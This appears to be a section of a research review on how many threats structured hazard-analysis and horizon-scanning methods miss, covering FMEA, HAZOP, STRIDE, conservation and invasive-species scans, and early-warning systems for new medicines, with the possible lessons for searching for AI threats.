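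Two teams of pharmacists in Colombo agreed much more closely than the English teams. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, report that the teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes for dispensing medicines, with 69 of the 90 entries in common, compared with 34 of 100 for the English teams on the same count. The Colombo pharmacists may have come closer to a complete list. But they belonged to one department, had attended the same safety workshop and had the same facilitator, so they may also have missed the same failures. Broad matching played some part too, since the published table condenses the 69 entries into 24 shared failures. We can't tell which explanation is right without incident reports to compare the lists with.

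*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service that monitors patients on the anticoagulant warfarin. Five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA. Five others with matching jobs used SWIFT (structured what-if technique), in which a facilitator asks at each step what would happen if something departed from normal practice. Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service.

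The FMEA group listed 72 risks in six hours and the SWIFT group 61 in two, although the FMEA group also spent time on scoring and further analysis. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. None of the FMEA group's 12 highest-rated risks had a full match on the SWIFT list. Potts and colleagues estimated that there were 190 risks in total, and the two lists together included about 110 of them.

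Earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a central problem, but it hardly appeared in either workshop. Nobody in the workshops mentioned hygiene, needle safety or mismatches between the electronic record and the patient's own paper record. The FMEA group listed the failure to make sure that a patient understands a new dose. But when the wider subject of patients' understanding came up, the group "parked" it because it did not fit the procedure.

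Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the diagram, which covered only the steps under the service's direct control. The method helped both groups search the diagram thoroughly but gave them no reason to consider what it left out, including some of the most serious risks. Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

### HAZOP and the claim about half of all scenarios

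A HAZOP team works from a detailed drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments. It divides the plant into sections, such as a single pipe or vessel, and states what each is meant to do. One pipe, for example, should carry cooling water to a reactor at a certain rate. The team then combines guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the water, perhaps a failed pump or a closed valve, then what would happen to the reactor and which safeguards would help. It records the answers and moves to the next combination. On a hospital ward, the guideword "no" might have led someone to think of a missed dose.

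HAZOP was a tentative approach in the early 1970s and is now almost universally accepted, according to *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017). Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call it a cornerstone of the hazard analyses that US process safety rules require, and of risk assessments under the European Union's Seveso directives on major accidents. They add that nobody can guarantee that a team has reviewed every possibility. Even how the team divides the process into sections is partly a matter of judgement. The consultancy Primatech expects different divisions to give equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proved this empirically.

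*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) says that in studies that checked after an incident whether analysts had predicted it, "figures of only half of the important scenarios identified are common". The paper attributes this to various studies over the years.

The closest primary source is Suokas and Pyy (1988), *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from an accident databank. They judged that analysts applying the methods across the whole plant would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. That figure covers HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods together, and it rests on judgements about hypothetical analyses, not on reports that real teams had written beforehand. Evaluators who know how an accident happened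 may easily overestimate what a team would have seen. Caseley and colleagues take a figure of 71% from Suokas for HAZOP against accident reports, so estimates can differ considerably. "About half" is a reasonable summary of the 1988 exercise, but it isn't a measured recall rate for HAZOP.

Suokas and Pyy judged that the methods would identify 66% of the physical contributors to accidents, 49% of the human ones, and 33% of those to do with management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the process state were the hardest to find. They expected analysts to cover management and information factors mostly in general terms, so strict matching would give a figure lower than 33%. Pasman and Rogers likewise name human error and organisational failure as weak points of HAZOP. These weaknesses are to be expected, because HAZOP's prompts concern flows and pressures,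 and the drawing doesn't show events such as a missed handover between shifts.

The consultancy Process Improvement Institute is less pessimistic. Drawing on its experience of leading thousands of HAZOPs, it says that well-run studies find nearly all major accident scenarios. When studies missed some, it says, the client had usually declined to include start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and 70–80% of major accidents happen during such non-routine operations. The firm sells HAZOPs, so its account deserves less weight than an audit. Even if it is right, recall could still be low in practice, because a faultless HAZOP of normal running would leave out the conditions in which most major accidents occur. As at the warfarin clinic, the most important omissions would come from a decision made before the analysis began.

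Engineers have also tried to have computers generate the scenarios, which would make the analysis depend less on a team's stamina. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) describes human imagination as one of the main limits on these methods. Pasman and Rogers report that experts judged only about 10–30% of one program's scenarios correct and useful, although other developers claim much better results.

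### Does structure beat no structure?

Whether a recall of 36% is good depends on what the same students would have found without a method. None of the studies below included a comparison group that worked without one.

| Study | Method | Threats counted against | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | STRIDE | The method's own catalogue | 36%, then 31% |
| Shebl and colleagues | FMEA, two teams combined | Earlier incidents in the same trust | 59% |
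| Gilmore and Rowbottom | FMEA | Two years of local incidents | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | FMEA | Reports over the next 15 months | 68% of reports, about 41% of types |
| Suokas and Pyy | HAZOP and three others | Contributors to past incidents, judged afterwards | 55% |

The figures aren't a ranking of the methods either, because each study used a different reference list. STRIDE comes out worst partly because its reference list is long and detailed, while a hospital database contains only what staff noticed and chose to report.

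A side observation by Scandariato and colleagues comes closest to testing whether structure helps. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before using STRIDE and again afterwards. The first time, every team neglected how users should prove their identity, although the instructions had told them to address it, and no team had a rule about who could delete information. After using STRIDE, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, limits on session length, and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real publisher. STRIDE probably helped, but no team revisited its requirements without it, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time and familiarity with the system.

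Controlled experiments have mostly compared one structured method with another. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students used one of two versions of STRIDE, going through a diagram either element by element or interaction by interaction. The versions did not differ significantly in precision or in correct threats per hour, though the study could not show that they were equivalent. The original 2018 experiment had found a significant difference in recall, the measure most relevant to missed threats. The replication did not measure recall, so that finding is still unconfirmed. Mbaka and Tuma also describe two trials of a visual method, CORAS, against a textual one, SREP. The visual method was more effective for identifying threats in the first trial, but in the second the two methods were equivalent in the quality of the threats.

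Other studies measure how many threats people report or how acceptable they find a method. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 students identified more threats with attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps, than with written misuse scenarios, but nobody checked whether the threats were correct. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, compared how acceptable 38 students found three kinds of diagram. Acceptability matters because people won't keep using a method they dislike, but it doesn't show how many of the real threats a method finds.

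In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) made a more realistic comparison, using practitioners in the vehicle industry. They gave two teams six hours to analyse an app that updates a vehicle's control units. A team of three used standard STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. A team of four, including a trainee, used eSTRIDE, a risk-first version. In eSTRIDE, the team decides which assets matter most and looks only for threats to those.

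The standard team found 12 correct threats and the risk-first team found 13. But the risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the standard team found. The standard team also listed another 15 threats in too little detail to judge, such as a note that somebody could hack the phone. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds a second industrial case and again reports equal totals and twice as many high-priority threats.

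With so few teams, differences between the people could explain much of this. If the result holds, it suggests that a team can change which threats it misses without finding more threats. That is worthwhile when the team knows what is valuable, but riskier with a new technology, because the team won't look for threats to anything it failed to recognise as important at the start. In the 2019 case, the risk-first team's rules caused it to miss three threats that the standard team found, though none was high priority.

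Researchers have directly tested freer methods at least once. In 2016, they compared STRIDE with two alternatives, using scenarios about aircraft maintenance and a drone swarm (Mead, Shull and colleagues, *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method*, 2020). One alternative was Security Cards, a deck that prompts people to brainstorm about attackers' motives and abilities. It was designed to bring in more creativity and move away from checklists, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018). The other alternative was persona non grata, in which the team invents a particular villain and works out what that person would attack.

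The STRIDE teams reported few false threats, but their results varied, seemingly depending on who was in the team. Together, the Security Cards teams found almost every type of threat, but they also reported many false ones. The persona non grata teams were the most consistent and also reported fewer false threats, but they tended to find the same limited set of types and miss the same others.

These results favour Security Cards for searches where missing a threat is worse than listing a false one. However, they come from one trial, and a deck of prompts is still a kind of structure. The Software Engineering Institute, the Carnegie Mellon centre behind this research, has reviewed twelve threat modelling methods and recommends none over the others. Industrial comparisons, like the student experiments, lack a group working without a method. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), for instance,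 sets real HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry against a structured what-if examination by people with fresh eyes.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give similar groups the same documents and hours, and assign each group STRIDE, Security Cards or no method. The assessors should not know which group wrote which list. The reference list should include real incidents and valid threats from every group, so that groups get credit for valid ideas outside existing catalogues. Equal hours matter as much as the reference list. Westgard quotes an average of 96 staff hours for a hospital FMEA, and eight people might find a good deal in that time without any method.

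## What did conservation horizon scans catch, and can their misses be counted?

HAZOP and FMEA teams start with a drawing or flowchart of something that already exists, but conservationists looking for the next threat to wildlife have nothing similar to work through. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme for introducing biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Many people, including some conservationists, stressed the environmental benefits at first and only later recognised the drawbacks of producing the fuels. Sutherland and Ockendon write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists were unprepared for this, although they could perhaps have foreseen it if they had been looking. In 2009 Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, and his colleagues ran the first of their annual global scans, and the early lists are now old enough to check.

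### From 96 submissions to 15 issues

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth scan. Its 26 panel members were scientists, practitioners and policy-makers. Each looked for little-known developments that might affect biodiversity in the next 5–10 years. They drew on their own research and asked around by email, on social media and in conversation, reaching an estimated 700 people. Each member then submitted two to five issues, 96 in total.

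The organisers excluded six issues about changes in government funding as out of scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88 issues. Members privately scored these from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact, and the organisers converted the scores to ranks. On the resulting shortlist, the organisers merged another pair, replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered, and marked three as too well known because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them. Members could ask to keep a well-known or low-ranked issue, and they kept one this way. That left 35 issues for discussion.

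Before the workshop in September 2025, each member studied four or five issues submitted by others. The panel discussed all 35, scored each one again after discussing it, and published the 15 with the best median ranks. One is the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones leave behind, which can kill birds and mammals. Another is the effect of weight-loss drugs on demand for farmland. A third is mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror-image molecules. Nobody has made such cells yet, but they might evade immune systems.

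The repeated private scoring comes from the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. In RAND's version, members who give extreme answers must justify them. CSER, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contrasts this with a newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which doesn't aim for consensus. Members argue openly about their differences, then each gives a final estimate in private, and the facilitator combines the estimates. The conservation panel calls its method a modified Delphi, but its open workshop followed by individual scoring also resembles IDEA.

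Each step is meant to correct for a particular weakness in how groups judge. Some of the reasons below come from Wintle and colleagues, who describe the standard version of the procedure.

| Step | Weakness it is meant to counter |
|---|---|
| Asking people outside the panel for ideas | Members know mainly their own fields |
| Scoring in private | Members defer to senior or confident colleagues |
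| Giving members the list in different orders | Tired members score the last items carelessly |
| Asking who has already heard of an issue | Panels drift towards familiar topics |
| Concealing who submitted an issue | Members judge the person and not the idea |
| Having non-specialists investigate an issue | Specialists start with preconceptions |
| Scoring again after discussion | First scores rest on little information |
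| Using medians instead of means | A few extreme scores can decide the result |

Nearly all of these steps improve the choice among issues that somebody has already submitted. Only the initial canvassing does much to bring in threats that would otherwise be missed, and it depends on whom the members know. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, so new technology is one area where omissions can be expected.

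Medians can also hide a danger that only a minority recognises. If nine of 26 members recognise a serious danger and the other 17 do not, the median reflects the view of the 17. The rule that lets members rescue a low-ranked issue gives some protection, as does CSER's suggestion of secretly asking some participants to criticise any emerging consensus. But a rescued issue still needs support from most of the panel in the second round.

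### The first list, ten years later

For the first scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues scored 61 issues from 1 to 10, discussed 41 and published 15. In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed those 15 and judged that five had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one low effects, and that three had not emerged. The five with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to observe the environment. Changes in the bacteria that remove nitrogen from coastal waters were among the topics that had not grown in importance.

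According to Wintle and colleagues, the reviewers reached these judgements by writing a short review of each topic, counting scientific and news articles about it before and after 2009, and using Delphi-style scoring to rate its change in importance. Eight of the review's nine authors had also co-authored the original scan. People who chose a topic may be inclined to think it mattered, so outside raters would have been more convincing, though the overlap doesn't make the ratings wrong.

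The scan's precision was 33% (5 of 15) if only widespread effects count as success, and 73% (11 of 15) if moderate effects count too. Sutherland and Ockendon give an even more favorable summary, that almost all the issues have increased in importance.

The review's wording for the top rating, "widespread salience and effects", also mixes attention with consequences. Synthetic meat received this rating in 2019, before any company had sold meat grown from animal cells. Its effect on farmland and fish stocks, the reason for listing it, must have been close to nil, so the rating presumably reflects investment and news coverage.

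Better evidence of foresight comes from a survey of 12 conservation organisations in 2010, repeated in 2018. In the first survey, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of using phones as environmental sensors. By 2018, awareness of every topic had risen. The panel had therefore picked at least one major problem when most of the organisations that would have to deal with it were unaware of it.

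The scan had not discovered the microplastics problem, though. Its 2009 entry already cited research showing that the particles pass along the food chain. Another entry warned of invasive lionfish in the Atlantic, which were first recorded off the eastern United States in 1992 and had since reached very high densities in the Bahamas. The scan spread specialists' knowledge to a wider profession, which is valuable but requires some specialist to have noticed the threat first.

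The scan itself may also have caused some of the later awareness. WILDLABS, an online network for conservation technology, quotes Nicola Frost of the charity Fauna & Flora International as saying that the charity developed its work on marine microplastics in response to earlier scans. If many organisations and researchers reacted this way, the article counts and the survey partly measure the scan's publicity. That would be good for conservation, but it would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

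A warning that leads to prevention can look like a false alarm to an auditor who checks only whether the threat occurred. The 2016 list included unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where melting sea ice was opening new waters. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years.

The Arctic case comes from the 2026 article, which looks back at six of the issues from 2016. Another of the six was artificial superintelligence. The article highlights its "rapid development", but the effects it describes come from AI that identifies species and analyses images and sound recordings. It warns that such tools may shift conservation money towards large organisations that can work remotely, to the detriment of local knowledge and field skills. This counts as a correct prediction under lenient matching, because the 2016 entry also concerned AI, but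 probably not under strict matching, because that entry was about the applications of superintelligence and whether anyone was considering the environment. The article gives no reason for choosing these six issues, so they cannot provide a success rate for the 2016 list.

### What the 2009 panel left out

The ten-year review begins with the 15 topics the panel chose, so it measures precision. A threat the panel left out could have transformed conservation without changing the result. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* has the same limitation. It starts from an old list of research questions and identifies those that few review articles have addressed since. It cannot show what the list should have included. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that the issues scans missed still need to be studied.

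The later scans supply a few candidates. The 2026 list includes three large physical changes that were already under way or began within a few years of the first scan:

- Soils worldwide lost about 1,614 billion tonnes of water between 2000 and 2002, and another 1,009 billion by 2016.
- Between 2003 and 2022, sunlight came to penetrate less deeply across 21% of the world's oceans.
- The surface of the Southern Ocean, which had been growing less salty since the 1980s, began to grow saltier in 2015, contrary to what models had projected.

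None of these was among the 15 topics of 2009. The first two are strictly omissions, because the changes had begun when the panel met. It would be unfair to blame the panel for missing the soil loss, because researchers did not publish the analysis that revealed it until 2025. A scan collects signals that other people have produced, so better scoring or a longer workshop would not have helped. An audit of omissions should therefore separate threats that had published evidence at the time from threats that nobody could yet have detected.

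Three examples don't give a recall rate either. Calculating one would require an independent list of the decade's important conservation issues, and the scans' own rules make that list harder to compile because it should include only issues that were poorly known when the panel met. In 2025, for example, the panel left out cuts to conservation funding because they were already happening and widely discussed. An auditor in 2035 may well regard those cuts as one of the decade's most damaging events, but they would not count as a threat the panel failed to foresee. The organisers already ask members which issues they have heard of, and similar records from outside the panel would help an auditor decide which issues were poorly known at the time.

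It would be easier to find out whether the 2009 panel discarded something important. It received 61 issues and published 15, and the ten-year review did not follow up the other 46. If a major issue of the following decade was among those 46, the scoring eliminated it. If a missed issue was not among them, the members and their contacts never raised it, and the remedy would be a wider search.

Following up the rejected issues would also test whether the scoring improves the selection. If 30 of the 46 had at least moderate effects, that would be 65%, not far below the 73% for the chosen topics, and the panel's two rounds of scoring would have made little difference. If only five did, the scoring would look very effective. The organisers could make this follow-up possible for future scans by publishing every submission, as the Antarctic scan did.

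### An audit that counts the misses

Omissions are much easier to count for invasive species. Each species has a name, and biologists and volunteers record new arrivals, so it is possible to check whether an earlier list included them. In 2013, experts reviewed 591 non-native species not yet established in Great Britain. They shortlisted 92 that they thought likely to arrive within ten years, establish themselves and harm wildlife. *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2025) checked the list against records up to the end of 2022.

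Thirty-one of the 92 species had arrived, a precision of 34%. The ranking was informative at the top, where nine of the first ten species arrived, compared with three of the next ten and about a quarter of those ranked below 30. Success also varied by type of organism. Seven of the nine land invertebrates arrived, but only two of the 18 freshwater invertebrates did, perhaps partly because people are more likely to notice an insect than a small animal in a river.

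Over the same period, another 112 non-native species arrived that were not on the list, so the scan predicted 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%. Peyton and colleagues point out that the 22% figure is too harsh, because the 2013 panel was looking only for harmful species and would have left out harmless ones on purpose. In a quick review of the 112, they judged that 24 may be harmful and another 22 are uncertain. The last two rows of the table use these figures to calculate recall for harmful species.

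| Arrivals counted as real threats | Total | On the 2013 list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded non-native species | 143 | 31 | 22% |
| Listed species, plus unlisted ones that are possibly harmful or uncertain | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Listed species, plus unlisted ones that are possibly harmful | 55 | 31 | 56% |

The scan missed between 44% and 60% of the arrivals that might matter. FMEA and HAZOP had similar results, although the reference lists are too different for a close comparison. Peyton and colleagues conclude that horizon scanning is a successful way to predict arrivals. The result for the top ten supports them, but a border agency that relied on the list alone would have been unprepared for at least 24 species that may do harm.

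Even 56% is probably somewhat generous, because all 31 listed arrivals count as real threats, though only nine had formed lasting populations by 2022 and eradication campaigns had removed three more. One of the 31 is a lionfish that was seen but not caught. Counting it was lenient, since it may have been a different species from the one listed, a lionfish that is spreading in the Mediterranean. People also watch more closely for listed species, which makes unlisted arrivals more likely to go unrecorded. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed.

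Some of the successes may also have been easy to predict. Nineteen of the 31 species had turned up in Britain before the 2013 scan without establishing themselves. In Peyton and colleagues' statistical model, a listed species with such a history had a 52% chance of arriving, compared with 23% for one without. An official with a database could have listed every harmful species previously seen in Britain, and nobody has tested whether the experts did better than such a list would have.

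The list may have done the most good by ranking the yellow-legged hornet, which preys on honeybees and other pollinators, among its top ten. The government set up an alert system, and teams destroyed 109 nests between 2016 and 2023. The hornet arrived but has not established itself, so the prediction seems only half right, as with many threats that safeguards stop. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) similarly argues that the global scans aim at preparedness more than accuracy. But preparedness also depends on recall, because nobody sets up an alert for a species missing from the list.

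### Why the species were missing

Peyton and colleagues suggest four reasons why the 2013 experts may have overlooked the 24 species: no information about the harm a species does, no information about how it travels, no sign that anyone was trading it, or no specialist in that group of organisms on the panel. They did not trace individual cases. It is also unclear how many of the 24 were among the 591 species that the experts reviewed. If most were, the experts considered them and ranked them too low. Somebody could check this, because the organisers of later scans reused the earlier long lists.

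In Britain's most recent scan, *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, Roy, Rorke and colleagues (2025) list 145 species. They acknowledge that several species have arrived that were on no earlier list, including the blood cockle, a shellfish, and they recommend a critical review of why these were missed. Such a review would be more useful than another count of successes, because it could show whether the omissions have a common cause.

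One cause is how the experts were divided. They worked in five groups, covering plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and marine species, and no group was responsible for fungi or microbes. Yet Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that invasive species cost Britain about £3.9 billion a year, largely because of ash dieback, a tree disease caused by a fungus. The 2013 scan could not have predicted ash dieback, which had already reached Britain, but its groups were also unlikely to list the next disease of that kind. Unless the organisers add a group, later scans will probably have the same blind spot.

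The other cause is that the instructions for the 2025 scan direct experts towards species with a documented history of invading and causing harm in places with a similar climate. This keeps the search manageable and probably raises precision. But Peyton and colleagues cite research showing that about a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no earlier history of invasion, and they doubt that scanning can ever predict every arrival. A search for AI threats that listed only those with a past incident would have the same weakness, and it would be worse for novel threats, because none of them would have a history.

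## How accurate are early-warning systems for health technologies?

A new medicine has a long documented history before any health service buys it. Its maker registers trials, publishes results, briefs investors and applies to a regulator for permission to sell it. Early-warning systems follow these signals so that health services can plan ahead. *Ready for the future?* (Vogler, 2022) describes the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir as a turning point. It arrived "rather unexpectedly" in 2014 at a very high price, and policy-makers admitted that they had not prepared for it. Governments then called for better warning, but in 2019 only six of 44 countries in and around Europe reported scanning systematically for new medicines.

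### From the drug pipeline to a shortlist

The HTA Glossary describes an *early warning system* as a stable unit that identifies new technologies likely to have a large impact on health services, filters and prioritises them, and assesses that impact. These technologies include medicines, devices and diagnostic tests. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* (Eriksson, Wettermark and colleagues, 2017) explains how one medicines-only system works.

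A small team, mostly pharmacists, looks for medicines and new uses of existing ones that regulators will probably authorise within one to three years. The team meets drug companies every year to hear what they are developing. It also checks regulators, journals, conference proceedings, trial registries and other countries' warning systems, some of them daily, and keeps a database of every medicine it finds. It then filters these by criteria such as the number of patients, the severity of the disease, the likely cost, safety concerns and media interest. Outside experts write short summaries of the medicines that pass, and the team meets every three months to choose which ones to prioritise. The county councils that pay for care receive an early assessment report on each medicine chosen.

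An auditor of this system has two sources of data that an auditor of a conservation scan lacks. The European Medicines Agency publishes its decisions on new medicines, which provide a list of candidates that the scanners did not compile. Sales records show which of those medicines the health service bought in quantity. The auditor can therefore count the medicines that the scanners passed over but that later sold heavily.

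### Scoring a scan like a medical test

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by comparing its results with who turns out to be ill. They call recall "sensitivity" and precision the "positive predictive value". A third measure, specificity, is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears.

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, applied these measures to Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre. They counted a technology as significant if experts judged, three to five years after the prediction, that it had made an impact. Sensitivity was 71%, specificity 73% and the positive predictive value 14%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 36% to 92%, roughly what five hits and two misses would give. Very few technologies proved significant, so one more miss would have changed the sensitivity substantially.

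A Swedish audit used sales rather than expert opinion to judge which medicines proved significant. *Evaluation of the Swedish Early Awareness and Alert System*, the conference abstract that first reported the audit, treats the decision to prioritise a medicine like a diagnostic test result and checks it against sales in the second year after authorisation. The final analysis covered 253 medicines that the European regulator processed from 2010 to 2015. A medicine counted as significant if its annual sales in Sweden exceeded €4 million, about 0.1% of the country's spending on drugs.

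| | Sales above €4 million | Sales below €4 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | 16 | 55 | 71 |
| Not prioritised | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 253 |

The team prioritised 16 of the 21 big sellers (76% sensitivity) and passed over 177 of the other 232 medicines (76% specificity). Choosing 71 medicines at random would have caught about six of the big sellers, so the team's selection was much better than chance. Among the medicines it did not prioritise, 97% stayed below the threshold, only slightly higher than the 92% among all the medicines.

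Precision was only 23% (16 of 71), but many of the other 55 weren't false alarms in the usual sense. The team chose some because they treated a disease in a new way, and chose an obesity drug partly because the team expected media interest. Sales figures can't show whether those choices were right. They may also miss some correct warnings, since a council that reads a critical report may decide to buy less of the drug.

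Sensitivity also varied across the audit's alternative analyses, from 65% with a lower sales threshold to 100% for cancer and immune-system drugs. The 76% figure is based on only 21 big sellers, so the true value could plausibly be from about 53% to 92%.

### Found but not chosen

All five of the Swedish misses were in the team's database, which contained all 253 medicines, so recall at the identification step was 100%. The team chose not to select the five because it had already covered similar medicines or because they were already on sale. Two were hepatitis C drugs that it left out because it had already selected sofosbuvir.

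No other method in the earlier sections comes near that figure, but the test was easy because the 253 medicines came from the files of the European regulator, a source the Swedish team routinely checks. The audit does not report how early each medicine entered the database, which would be a better measure of the quality of the search.

It does report that half the assessments appeared less than 87 days before authorisation and a quarter less than 40 days before, whereas Vogler describes reports as available about six months ahead. A warning six weeks ahead may be of little use for a drug that needs new clinics or trained staff.

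The audit also left out new uses of medicines already on the market, because the sales figures don't show what a drug was used for. The scanners do look for such uses, which accounted for most of the 33 assessment reports that the auditors excluded. This gap matters for AI, where a new threat may well come from a new use of an existing system.

British scanners checked the timing of company forecasts in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016), which covered 194 new drugs and new uses that the European regulator authorised between 2009 and 2013. The British centre had a company's forecast of the application or licence date for 123 of them. It may have known about some of the other 71 without having a date for them. Of the forecast licence dates, 24% were right to within a month, and most of the wrong ones were too early.

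Drug companies know their own products well but still often misjudge when they will arrive. Their forecasts were right in 9 of 45 cases when made more than two years ahead, and only slightly more often, in 17 of 63 cases, when made later. The paper's abstract gives almost two-thirds for the later forecasts, but its results section shows that this is the share of all accurate forecasts that were made in the last two years before arrival (17 of 26).

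The experts who help filter the list can also be wrong. For *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation* (2007), Douw and Vondeling asked six Danish oncologists in 2000 which of 19 new cancer drugs would affect Danish health care. The oncologists were good at spotting drugs that would make little difference but missed 37% of those for which doctors needed guidance, according to *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016). In a separate American exercise, 5 of 20 predictions about four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery, were inaccurate. Doos and colleagues found little research on the accuracy of such forecasts, although 13 of the 15 forecasting exercises they reviewed relied on experts.

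### Audits that start from the scanners' own list

Spain's RedETS network scans for health technologies other than medicines, such as devices and tests. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, report that it identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. They checked these against full health technology assessments, the detailed studies that agencies carry out before advising a health service. In a preliminary analysis of technologies from the main sources (the biomedical press, PubMed and industry), 31% later had a full assessment, and the network had identified all of them three years before the assessment.

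The 31% figure measures precision, and may underestimate it, because devices the network found in 2022 had little time to be assessed. It doesn't show how many technologies the network missed. The three sources supplied about 223 of the 338 technologies, of which about 69 (31%) were fully assessed. The network missed hardly any if Spanish agencies fully assessed 75 such technologies in the period, but about two-thirds if they assessed 200. To count the misses, the audit would have to start from the assessments and look for each technology in the scanners' records. The audit's figures may also change, as the Swedish study's sensitivity did when it fell from 85.7% in the conference abstract to 76.2% in the final analysis.

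Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* that Singapore's Agency for Care Effectiveness identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023 and evaluated 20. They compared these 20 with the top ten trends that Canada's assessment agency had named in 2022, and 14 (70%) matched. This was a very lenient test, because the trends were fields such as wearables and artificial intelligence for diagnostics, and any product in those fields would have counted, whether or not hospitals ever adopted it.

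The 14 technologies fall into only five fields, which suggests that Singapore had not evaluated any technologies in about half of the Canadian trends. These omissions may not have been misses, because Singapore could have had good reasons to pass over those trends, and the longer list of 1,703 may have included them. Even a perfect match would have proved little if the two agencies rely on the same journals and company announcements.

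O'Malley and Jordan's 2009 audit of Australia's national scanning network started from technologies that had reached the health system. It took applications to the committee that advises on public funding for medical services and looked for those that the network had not summarised beforehand. O'Malley and Jordan (2011) defend the audit in *Reply to the letter by Mundy, Hiller, and Merlin*. Mundy, Hiller and Merlin (2011), in *The true role of horizon scanning in Australia*, dispute the use of these applications as the reference list. They argue that their network mainly serves public hospitals, whereas the committee deals with a different stream of funding. They add that the network, founded in November 2003, could not have warned of the first ten technologies on the list, which were already mature.

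The second objection is fair for applications made in 2004, but less fair for a May 2009 application that O'Malley and Jordan cite, for a method of repairing cartilage with a patient's own cells. The critics' strongest example is capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. The network first reported on it in November 2003, fifteen months after the committee received an application for it. The two sides also quote different versions of the official terms of reference on the network's purpose. Both had a professional interest, since the scanners' institution received government money for scanning and O'Malley advised on reimbursement. A system that stated in advance which technologies it was responsible for finding would avoid most of this argument.

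### What scanning reports leave out

An outside auditor needs to know where the scanners looked, what they found and what they rejected. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting checklist drawn up at the Innovation Observatory in Newcastle, now the UK's national scanning centre, and tries it on 17 of the centre's own reports from 2017 to 2024.

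| Item | Share of applicable reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including a technology | 100% |
| Sources searched | 94% |
| How the scanners selected technologies | 46% |
| Full search strategy | 38% |
| Limitations of the scanning process | 38% |
| Technologies considered and excluded, with reasons | 9% |
| Protocol or registration | 0% |
| How the scanners dealt with missing data | 0% |

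Some of the gaps can be explained. For example, confidentiality agreements can prevent a centre from publishing its protocol. The most damaging gap for an audit is the missing list of excluded technologies, because without it an outsider cannot tell which technologies a centre rejected and which it missed. The Swedish audit could tell them apart only because the team kept a database of everything it had identified.

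The new checklist only partly fixes this. Of its 35 items, 28 are mandatory, but the list of exclusions is one of the seven optional ones, and it has no item for comparing scanners' earlier predictions with what health services later adopted. The checklist is still a prototype, and its developers plan to consult outside experts, so both could change.

None of the 17 reports included wild cards, the field's name for unlikely events with very large effects. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues explain that the reports covered technologies expected fairly soon, for readers who wanted plausible innovations they could act on. That focus is sensible for a hospital budget, but even perfect accuracy in these reports would not show whether anyone can foresee rare and severe events, which matter most in a search for AI threats.

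### Why a registry makes the search easier

The Swedish team could find every medicine because a company must run trials and submit an application before it can sell a drug, and it generally wants payers to know what is coming. In Britain, the health ministry and the industry association also set up UK PharmaScan, a restricted database in which companies list the drugs they are developing. With this information, scanners start with a nearly complete list and spend their effort judging which entries matter.

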